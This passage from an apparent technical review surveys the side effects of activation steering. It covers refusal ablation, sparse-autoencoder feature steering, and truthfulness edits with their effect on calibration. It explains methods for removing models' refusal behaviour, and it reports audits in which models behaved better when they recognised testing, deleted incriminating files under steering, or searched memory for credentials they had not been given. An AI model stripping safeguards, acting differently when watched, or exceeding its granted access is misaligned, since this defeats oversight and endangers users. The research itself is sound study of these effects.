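The earlier two-dimensional example shows what the correction does. As before, the edit targets r = (1, 0), and u = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction that later layers need. Now let the average harmless activation be m = (2, 4), so that the mean reading along r is 2. Plain ablation turns m into (0, 4) and lowers its reading on u from 4.4 to 3.2, even though a perfectly average harmless input has nothing to remove. The corrected edit leaves m where it is. For the activation (3, 4), which has more of the target than average, plain ablation lowers the reading on u by 1.8 and the corrected edit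 lowers it by 0.6. In general the side effect is now

−(r·x − r·m)(r·u)

so it depends on how far an input is from the harmless average, and no longer on how far it is from zero.

LEACE also corrects for the mean, but in preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues it did not improve control over refusals and in many cases made it worse.

### Where ablation rewrites unrelated answers

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) measured how often this problem affects ordinary answers. The study covered eight chat models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and edited only the residual stream after the last layer, where the effect can be calculated exactly because no layers follow. Ablation at this point raises and lowers the scores of all possible next tokens in a fixed pattern. The cosine between the activation and the direction determines the pattern's strength, so an input is unaffected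 only if that cosine is zero.

Last-layer activations cluster around a shared average far from the origin. If the refusal direction overlaps with that average, ablation affects every input, even those unrelated to refusal. Dang and Ngo's alternative, centred ablation, removes the part of the refusal direction that overlaps with the average harmless activation.

In the example, the centred edit and Marshall and colleagues' mean-corrected edit treat some harmless activations differently. Take one that points the same way as the average but is 1.5 times as long, (3, 6). Its reading on u is 6.6. Because its reading on r is above average, the mean-corrected edit changes it to (2, 6), which lowers its reading on u to 6.0. The centred edit leaves it unchanged, because the centred direction is at right angles to the average. However, the centred edit has a weaker effect on the target, because the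 centred direction leaves out part of the original one.

Dang and Ngo gave each model 100 ordinary instructions and counted an answer as rewritten if its similarity to the original, on a string-matching measure, was below 0.5. The table covers five of the eight models. Overlap is the absolute cosine between the refusal direction and the average harmless activation.

| Model | Overlap | Plain ablation | Mean-corrected | Centred |
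|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.04 | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 88% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 46% | 73% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73% | 72% | 33% |

Across the eight models, plain ablation changed between 30% and 88% of the answers. But none of the three edits moved any model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by more than 0.7 points.

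Rewritten answers are not necessarily worse. When another language model compared the edited and original answers, it called most pairs a tie, and for plain ablation its preferences were within 10 points of even in every model. Some models also rewrite many answers for reasons unrelated to the average. Qwen 2.5 0.5B had an overlap of only 0.02, yet plain ablation changed 59% of its answers. One different word near the start can change the rest of an answer, so the differences between methods within one model are more informative than the percentages themselves. In the four models with an overlap above 0.3, centring reduced the share of rewritten answers by 12 to 40 points, while in the other four it changed that share by at most 5 points.

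The overlap can be calculated before the model generates any text. Across the eight models, it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the amount of rewriting that centring would prevent. Cosines predicted much less accurately in Raj's experiment, but he steered at earlier layers, with many more layers after them.

The mean-corrected edit did worse than plain ablation in both Llama models. Dang and Ngo attribute part of the problem to measuring the mean at the end of the prompt. Activations have a different average while the model is writing, so the correction used the wrong target value. Measuring the mean on generated text made the correction much more selective in Llama 3.1 8B, though still less selective than centring. The mean-corrected edit also caused the only clear loss of quality in the study, in Gemma 2 9B, where the judge preferred the original answer in 28% of comparisons and the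 edited one in 4.5%.

Plain ablation failed in a different way in Gemma 2 9B, where the output degenerated into repetition on half of the harmful test requests. Centring reduced this to 1% with about the same target effect. One widely used automatic judge classed 98.3% of the broken outputs as harmful and another classed only 1.7% as harmful, so researchers who relied on the first could mistake a broken model for a compliant one.

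These rewriting rates don't carry over directly to Arditi and colleagues' models, because their edit covers every layer and their KL filter would tend to discard directions that strongly affect harmless inputs. A difference of means used without such a filter lacks that protection.

Refusal may also be an unusually easy behaviour to ablate. Dang and Ngo repeated their experiment with happiness, sadness, anger and fear in short stories. At normal strength, the edits changed how often a judge detected the emotion by an average of 2.9 points. At three times that strength, centred ablation removed 60% of the emotion's vocabulary but lowered detection by only 19 points, and it rewrote 53% to 62% of unrelated answers. Dang and Ngo argue that refusal is easier to remove because a model commits to it within a few tokens, so intervening at those tokens is enough, whereas an emotion runs through the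 whole story.

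## Steering sparse-autoencoder features in Claude and Llama

The directions edited in the refusal experiments came from comparing two sets of labelled examples, so they could also reflect any other difference between the sets. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few parts, called features, many of which seem to correspond to a single concept. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge. If a feature represents only one concept, steering it should change little else.

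### How an SAE finds features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each value z_f by a direction d_f belonging to that feature and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ z_f d_f

Training adjusts both halves on a large number of activations so as to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_f|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs replace the second term with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. After training, they or another language model label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

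The earlier two-dimensional example shows why this might reduce side effects. Ablating r = (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) lowered its reading on the useful direction u = (0.6, 0.8) from 5 to 3.2. An SAE with one feature along r and another along u can represent the same activation as 5 units of u and none of r. The target concept is then absent, so switching off its feature leaves the activation unchanged and the reading on u at 5.

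The advantage disappears when someone strengthens a feature, because adding a multiple of r shifts the reading on u by as much as before, regardless of where r came from. Overlaps are also unavoidable in a large SAE. The one for Claude 3 Sonnet has millions of features, far more than the residual stream has dimensions, so they can't all be orthogonal.

### Adding, clamping and reconstruction error

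The simplest way to steer a feature is to add a multiple of its direction, as in ordinary activation steering. Clamping instead fixes the feature at a chosen value c, whatever its value was before:

x' = x + (c − z_f) d_f

Clamping a feature to c = 5 raises its activation by 5 on an input where it is inactive, but lowers it by 2 on an input where it is already 7. The same clamp can therefore strengthen a concept on one input and weaken it on another. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) used addition to avoid this.

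Written this way, both methods start from the original activation. An implementation can instead decode the edited feature values and replace the activation with the result, but this discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as 4.8u instead of 5u. The model then receives (2.88, 3.84), so the component along u drops to 4.8 before any steering. A researcher can measure this damage by running the model on the SAE's reconstruction without editing any features.

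Duan cites work by Engels and colleagues, who could predict a substantial part of the SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation, so the SAE must be losing some regular structure, not just noise. Adding the error back to the edited activation prevents this loss, but if part of the target concept lies in the error, steering the feature would leave that part unchanged.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

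Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure these effects systematically. The researchers picked 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, and added each one to the residual stream at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They tested knowledge with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They tested social bias with BBQ, a question-answering test covering nine kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

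Steering reduced MMLU accuracy least at strengths between −5 and 5, and accuracy fell steeply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA were similar, and some of the strongest settings made the model unusable. To the researchers' surprise, all 29 features had the same safe range on MMLU, even though they represented concepts as different as Asian food and opposition to abortion. This suggests that the loss of knowledge depends more on steering strength than on what the feature represents. The study didn't include a random-direction control, which could have tested that explanation. Small losses inside the safe range would have been hard to detect because the researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question.

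A model can keep its MMLU score and still stop doing what the user asked. In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, within the safe range, it gave one completion with "she" and then commented on the history of nursing as a female profession. At a strength of 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

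The same feature had a large effect on age bias, which it was not supposed to involve. As its strength rose from −5 to 5, the age bias score rose by 13% and the gender bias score, its target, by 10%. The feature's label might lead one to expect gender bias to fall. Anthropic points out that a label describes the texts on which a feature is active, and that strengthening the feature won't necessarily push the model's answers in the corresponding direction.

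Political answers shifted further. Over the same range of strengths, the "pro-life" feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Someone choosing a feature by its label to change answers about immigration would have picked the less effective one, and would not have expected the pro-life feature to affect those answers.

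The most encouraging result was that strengthening either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives" feature tended to lower all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. This feature left accuracy on BBQ roughly unchanged, while the neutrality feature lowered it slightly. The drop may have occurred because BBQ includes both questions that the text answers and questions that it leaves open. A model that has become more reluctant to choose between two people will look less biased on the open questions but make more mistakes on the answerable ones.

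Steering with a third feature, for political neutrality, raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral. Answering at random would presumably give about the same figure, so the result doesn't show whether steering made the model balanced or confused.

### Spillover from prompts

Prompts had side effects on these political questions too. Durmus and colleagues wrote five instructions that told the model what view of abortion to take, then measured its answers on both abortion and immigration.

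| View of abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

Changing the prompt from "generally for" to "generally against" changed abortion answers by 70 points and immigration answers by 35. The spillover was 50% of the target effect, compared with 43% for the pro-life feature. Between the two "strongly" worded prompts, abortion answers changed by 55 points and immigration answers by only 8. That 8-point difference is a poor measure of spillover, because the prompt that strongly supported abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than its milder version did.

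Some of this spillover may be legitimate, because people's opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together, and a model playing someone with one opinion may reasonably infer the other. The same association in the training text could explain why the pro-life feature affects both topics. Anthropic concluded that prompting and feature steering were about equally specific in this limited test. It did not measure MMLU scores under the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether prompting causes the kind of damage that strong feature steering did.

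### Auto Steer and prompting on exam questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy under feature steering and under prompting. For steering, the researchers used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and sets a target value for each feature. For prompting, the researchers put the request into the prompt.

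Sprejer and colleagues used 14 requests, ranging from "be concise and direct" to "be misleading and ambiguous", and 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Two Llama models wrote out their reasoning before giving each answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the text from 1 to 5 for coherence and how well it fitted the request.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
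|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Fit to request | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 70B | Fit to request | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B | MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 70B | Coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

With Auto Steer, the 8B model got 46% of the questions right, compared with 66% under prompting. The 70B model got 73%, compared with 87%. Coherence also fell sharply, and the 8B model's fell to a level rated as minimal on the grading scale. Prompting did not reduce either model's accuracy or coherence.

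The losses varied greatly between requests. Auto Steer's accuracy on the 8B model was 61% for "persuasive", 32% for "humorous" and 25% for "educational". Most MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The losses may not all be due to lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues marked a response as wrong if it never gave an answer in the required format, and incoherent responses often didn't.

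With 171 questions, random sampling variation in a single accuracy score is roughly 7 or 8 points either way. This can't explain the average drop of 18 points relative to the unsteered 8B model, but it could easily explain the 2-point gain from prompting. Three questions per subject are also far too few to show whether steering hurts mathematics more than history.

A bigger weakness is that the two methods changed behaviour by different amounts. On the 70B model, the prompt improved the fit to the request by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer, and a prompt that changes so little will do little damage. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so their results don't show how much accuracy the model would have lost at a weaker setting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, steering the same feature could do almost no damage or severe damage, depending on the strength.

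The results for the combined method suggest that the lower accuracy on exam questions isn't simply a result of giving funny or emotional answers. On the 8B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer made the answers fit the request better and also raised accuracy by almost 7 points. If the requested behaviour were causing the damage, more of it should have lowered accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues likewise attribute the damage to the way Auto Steer changes activations.

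Automatic selection may have caused some of the damage. Auto Steer finds features by comparing two sets of examples, so it can pick up unintended differences between them, a problem SAEs were supposed to avoid. It also changes several features together, so the result is poor evidence about steering one carefully chosen feature. But *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports similar damage outside Auto Steer, with lower benchmark scores after steering refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model.

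### Predicting side effects before steering

A better way to choose features would be to find out in advance which ones have few side effects. Duan tested whether this is possible in four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 300 features per model, Duan added the feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently adding the direction changed the next-token scores across passages. Collateral is the number of features at a later layer that changed by more than a small threshold, usually divided by the size of the overall effect on the next-token scores.

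For a small push, the change in a later feature j is approximately

Δu_j ≈ a (g_j · d_f)

where the gradient g_j is the direction in which that later feature is most sensitive. This is the earlier rule for steering, a(r·u), with g_j in place of u. A direction that overlaps with many such gradients should disturb many features. Calculating all the gradients takes a lot of computation, so Duan looked for cheaper clues. They included how closely a feature's direction is surrounded by others, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction feeds straight into the next-token scores.

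Duan fitted a regression to some of the features and used it to predict how many features each of the others would disturb. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama. These predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. The best single predictor varied by model. It was the crowding around a feature's direction in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on next-token scores in Llama.

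Duan then steered features that the regression had classed as clean or messy, using new passages. In Llama, steering the clean features disturbed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect, but the effects were no more stable. In GPT-2 small, the clean features did better on both measures. In Pythia 70M, only stability improved reliably, and in Gemma, the clean features caused about 4% less collateral damage. With a Llama SAE that had four times as many features, the regression could still predict side effects, but using it to choose features improved only stability.

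This could save work for someone who wants to steer many features in one model, although they would first have to steer a few hundred to fit the regression. We don't know whether it would prevent the damage in the Claude and Auto Steer experiments, because Duan applied only one small push at one token, and disturbing a feature doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong or biased.

### Feature steering in safety audits

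Anthropic also steers features when it audits new models, to find out why they behave as they do. Side effects matter here because they can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether a model is safe. For example, a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. To check for this, the auditors suppress the features involved and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, they need to rule out the possibility that the steering damaged the model.

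Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares the effects of steering with chosen and random features. The auditors suppressed ten SAE features and four directions computed from pairs of prompts, all chosen for a likely connection to evaluation awareness. They used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, it never did. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate to as much as 8–9%, although for most it was between 0 and 5%. Steering with ten random SAE features, using vectors of the same length as those of the chosen features, produced no unethical actions.

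This makes general disruption a less likely explanation. However, the random features reduced the model's remarks about being tested by less than the chosen ones did, and Luo and colleagues showed with *SteerCheck* that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Steering with the random features may therefore have been a weaker intervention.

The system card contains less evidence about other damage. The auditors adjusted the steering strength by trial and error and used a classifier to exclude garbled transcripts, so the results omit the clearest breakdowns. In one remaining transcript, the steered model deleted the files without any of the written reasoning that usually precedes such an action. Anthropic acknowledges that steering the model may have "degraded its reasoning capabilities somewhat" and calls for more systematic ways to measure degradation and set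 the strength.

Steering can also reverse the intended effect without making the text incoherent. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it had not been given. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening the feature made the model call the task unsafe and refuse to continue, rather than search more. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model approached the task by ordinary means. In some other scenarios, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the risky action and disapproval of it. An auditor who tried only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature does.

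One of these audits, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, examined whether the model recognises that another model is grading its code. By June 2026, the auditors had failed to find usable SAE features for this and had gone back to directions computed from pairs of prompts. As a control, they used a direction computed from two sentences about a train, one arriving at a station and one leaving it. They kept the steering weak enough that any loss of output quality was negligible. They found that it mainly changed how the model presented its work, such as how often it declared that it had followed instructions, but they did not quantify the other effects.

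## Steering for truthfulness and the effect on calibration

Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, matters to anyone who uses that confidence to decide which answers to check. An edit meant to make a model more truthful would be especially misleading if it also made the model more confident in its mistakes. Li, Patel and colleagues introduced the best-known truthfulness edit, inference-time intervention (ITI), in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They tested it on LLaMA 7B and two chat models built from it. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers still use ITI as a baseline.

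### Choosing heads and shifting them

Each layer's attention step runs many heads in parallel. Each head produces a short vector, which a matrix maps into the residual stream. LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads, and ITI steers only a few of them.

To choose the heads, Li and colleagues used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Each comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled pairs of question and answer. They ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output x at the last token. For each head they then trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is true:

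p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly, while many others did no better than guessing. ITI edits the K heads whose probes were most accurate.

The truthful direction θ for each chosen head is the difference of means between true and false answers, scaled to length one. At every token the model writes, ITI changes the head's output to

x' = x + α σ θ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, so α is the steering strength in standard deviations. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15 after trying a range of values. The added vector is the same for every question.

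### Truthfulness gains and their cost

Li and colleagues compared ITI with fine-tuning and with a few-shot prompt, which puts example questions and answers before the real question. Each method used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions.

| LLaMA 7B | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Cross-entropy on web text | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 2.10 | 0.01 |
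| Few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | not reported | not reported |
| ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 2.48 | 0.40 |

The second column is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "I have no comment". Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of informative answers, which ITI reduced from about 97% to 89%. As the steering strength increased, the model declined to comment more often, and the combined score rose and then fell.

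ITI also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The rise in cross-entropy corresponds to 38% higher perplexity. The KL divergence between the original and modified models was 0.40, roughly equivalent to changing an even split between two words to 87 to 13. In Vicuna, one of the chat models, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6% but also doubled perplexity.

All three methods made LLaMA about equally truthful, so their side effects are fairly easy to compare. The few-shot prompt did not make the model less informative, so it had the smallest side effect on this measure. Fine-tuning reduced the share of informative answers to about 77% but hardly changed predictions on web text. The predictions changed so little partly by design, because Li and colleagues alternated the fine-tuning with further training on the same collection of web text they used to measure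 the change.

Accuracy on three other question sets rose under ITI without any retuning, from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the model only had to rank a true answer above a false one written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50%, and the Natural Questions result is barely better than that. Some of the edited model's answers were no better than the original's. For example, when asked where it never stops raining, the original model answered the rain forest and the edited model answered the desert.

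Later tests found smaller benefits. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) describes ITI's gains in Llama 2 7B Chat as modest, and the edited model scored only 27.8% for informativeness with the paper's grader. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones because, as *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) notes, OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models that Li and colleagues used as judges. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found that ITI raised a small Llama model's accuracy on four reasoning tests by 2.1 points. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticises ITI for steering every answer with the same strength, which can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

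### How confidence can change when answers don't

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is the option with the highest score, and its confidence in that answer depends on how far that score is above the others. Suppose four options have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Converting these to probabilities gives the top option 53%. If an edit doubles all the scores, the top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the option's probability rises to 78%.

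Expected calibration error (ECE) can. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, acc_b is the group's accuracy and conf_b is its average confidence. The table below uses ten invented answers, which are the same before and after the edit.

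| Answers (invented) | Right | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy questions | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Five hard questions | 2 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Accuracy is 60% both before and after the edit, but ECE rises from 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30. The model's confidence is now a much less reliable indicator of whether its answers are correct, mostly because the model is nearly as confident on the hard questions as on the easy ones.

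ECE can also miss damage. If an edit gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, ECE would be zero because 60% of them are right, but the user could no longer use confidence to tell which answers to check. Detecting this requires a measure of whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

Researchers use "confidence" to mean either the probability a model gives its answer or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. An edit can affect only one of them.

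### The evidence on ITI

Few researchers have measured calibration after an internal edit, except when they were trying to improve it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews how steering degrades general performance, but lists only effects on text quality, fluency and MMLU scores. Yang and colleagues graded fluency and relevance in their comparison of 23 methods, but not calibration.

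*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) tests ITI directly, as a baseline for the paper's own method. The table shows results from three of its multiple-choice tests, with ECE in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without → with ITI | ECE without → with ITI | ECE multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Mistral 7B | 61.86 → 61.86 | 8.58 → 26.01 | 3.03 |
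| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.25 → 63.93 | 4.84 → 14.67 | 3.03 |
| | DeepSeek 7B | 54.18 → 52.68 | 6.20 → 18.80 | 3.03 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Mistral 7B | 81.23 → 74.43 | 32.88 → 12.18 | 0.37 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.56 → 71.07 | 28.51 → 10.56 | 0.37 |
| | DeepSeek 7B | 76.43 → 70.03 | 29.48 → 10.92 | 0.37 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | Mistral 7B | 44.89 → 27.55 | 20.16 → 75.94 | 3.77 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.78 → 34.85 | 5.12 → 19.29 | 3.77 |
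| | DeepSeek 7B | 39.95 → 24.52 | 13.11 → 49.39 | 3.77 |

Until someone repeats the test, these results are weak evidence about how much ITI affects calibration. As the last column shows, ITI appears to multiply ECE by the same factor in all three models on each test, and on HellaSwag and Math-MC the accuracy figures are proportional too. The figures for a prompt-based baseline show much the same pattern. Three different models are unlikely to respond to an edit in such exact proportion, so the results can't count as three independent measurements. The same doubt applies to the Mistral result on ARC-Challenge, which would otherwise be a clear example of hidden damage, with identical reported accuracy and three times the calibration error.

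### Steering confidence directly

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) deliberately tried to change models' confidence, and it gives better evidence that steering can do so. It steered models against a direction associated with overstated confidence, in six combinations of model and question set. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell as steering strength increased, but in most combinations it was lowest at a moderate strength and then levelled off or rose.

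No single steering strength suits every question. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in all its answers but gets 90% of the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones. Lowering its stated confidence by 30 points everywhere would correct it on the hard questions but make it badly underconfident on the easy ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to predict the model's accuracy on each question, then sets the steering strength to match. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence to between a quarter and a seventh of its original value. Inference-time intervention (ITI) doesn't adjust the strength of its truthful vector in this way.

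*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks* steered a model towards internal states associated with confidence. This corrected many mistakes the model had made with low confidence, but according to the paper, the same steering may reinforce mistakes made with high confidence.

It is also unclear how much the choice of steering direction matters. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compared steering along a direction for ambiguous questions with steering along 20 random directions. The ambiguity direction did better than most of the random ones in some settings, but not consistently across datasets or ways of asking for confidence. Fine-tuning gave clearer results. It improved calibration on every task when restricted to directions related to ambiguity, and helped less when restricted to random directions.

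### Confidence after removing refusals or editing facts

Refusal ablation can lower TruthfulQA scores, by up to 21.8% in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). Its effect on stated confidence seems to vary by model. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with versions whose refusals a third party had removed. Each model read fixed briefings on 60 Polish companies, predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the coming week, and stated its confidence. The models made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks.

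Ablating the refusal direction raised Qwen's average confidence by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemma's by 0.008. No version predicted better than a coin flip, and the original Qwen was already highly confident, so the increase almost certainly made its calibration worse. When the models were asked to argue against their own predictions, ablation reduced the rate of words expressing uncertainty from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. The study is a draft by an independent researcher and has no random-direction control, so the change in confidence may not be specific to the refusal direction.

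Erasure could in principle do more harm. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) erased a direction for correctness from the activations of five models, after which a classifier could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. An edit with a different target might remove some of the same information if its direction overlapped with the one for correctness. However, the experiment tested a classifier, not the models' own confidence.

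The most careful study of side effects on a model's confidence looks at edits to facts stored in its weights. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 such edits to Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested the model on 174 facts he had not edited. Before each question he inserted a passage that either agreed with the model's original answer or asserted a different one. He then compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers to see which it favored and by how much. If the model's confidence is useful, the answers it favors most strongly should be right most often.

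Anand measured this by letting the model answer only when its preference was stronger than a cut-off, then averaging the error rate over all possible cut-offs. He compared LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, with MEMIT, which calculates changes to particular layers.

| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | ECE | Rise in average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 0.296 | 0 |
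| Random change of equal size | 62.50% | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 0.299 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 0.311 | 0.102 |

The LoRA model had exactly its original MMLU score and almost the same ECE, but its preferences had become a much worse guide to which answers were right. In the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. ECE misses this kind of damage, as in the invented example, where overall calibration looks fine but confidence no longer separates good answers from bad.

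General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the harm to the ranking. LoRA tripled perplexity, but random changes that raised perplexity by a similar amount and cut MMLU to 37.25% harmed the ranking less (0.088). The size of the effect is less certain, because when Anand repeated the LoRA experiment on Mistral 7B, the harm varied threefold depending only on the order of the edits. But the internal method did at least as much harm as fine-tuning.

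Fact editing may also distort a model's confidence in the edited answers themselves. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) notes that editing usually aims to give a single answer a probability of one, even though some questions have several reasonable answers. It proposes matching the spread of answers that people give instead. However, Anand cites a 2025 study in which editing left models underconfident about the facts it had changed.

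### What training does to calibration

Training a model to follow instructions and please human raters can also make its calibration worse, as OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed in 2023. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found the same effect in newer open models, using 22,267 factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 in the original version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.262 in the chat version, and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B. Most steering experiments start from chat models like these, so the model may be badly calibrated before any steering.

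*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training on problems with checkable answers, now a common way to improve reasoning, also makes models more overconfident. The way developers score answers contributes to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

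Further training can repair some of this damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on correct answers, some of them generated by the model itself, and restored the calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had degraded. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), using the model's own confidence as the training reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Prompts are less predictable. *SteerConf* (2025) found that asking GPT-3.5 to be "very cautious" or "very confident" usually moved its stated confidence in the intended direction, but milder wording sometimes had the opposite effect. None of these studies compared training or prompting with ITI at the same gain in truthfulness, so it is unknown which would harm calibration least.

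## What else changes when one behaviour is steered

Researchers usually test for one side effect at a time, such as changes in arithmetic after refusal ablation or in calibration after steering for truthfulness. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours in each of three open models and scored 67 behaviours each time. Steering a single behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Several researchers who focused on safety have found that steering for a harmless purpose makes models more willing to help with harmful requests, but they disagree about why.

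### The cross-effect matrix

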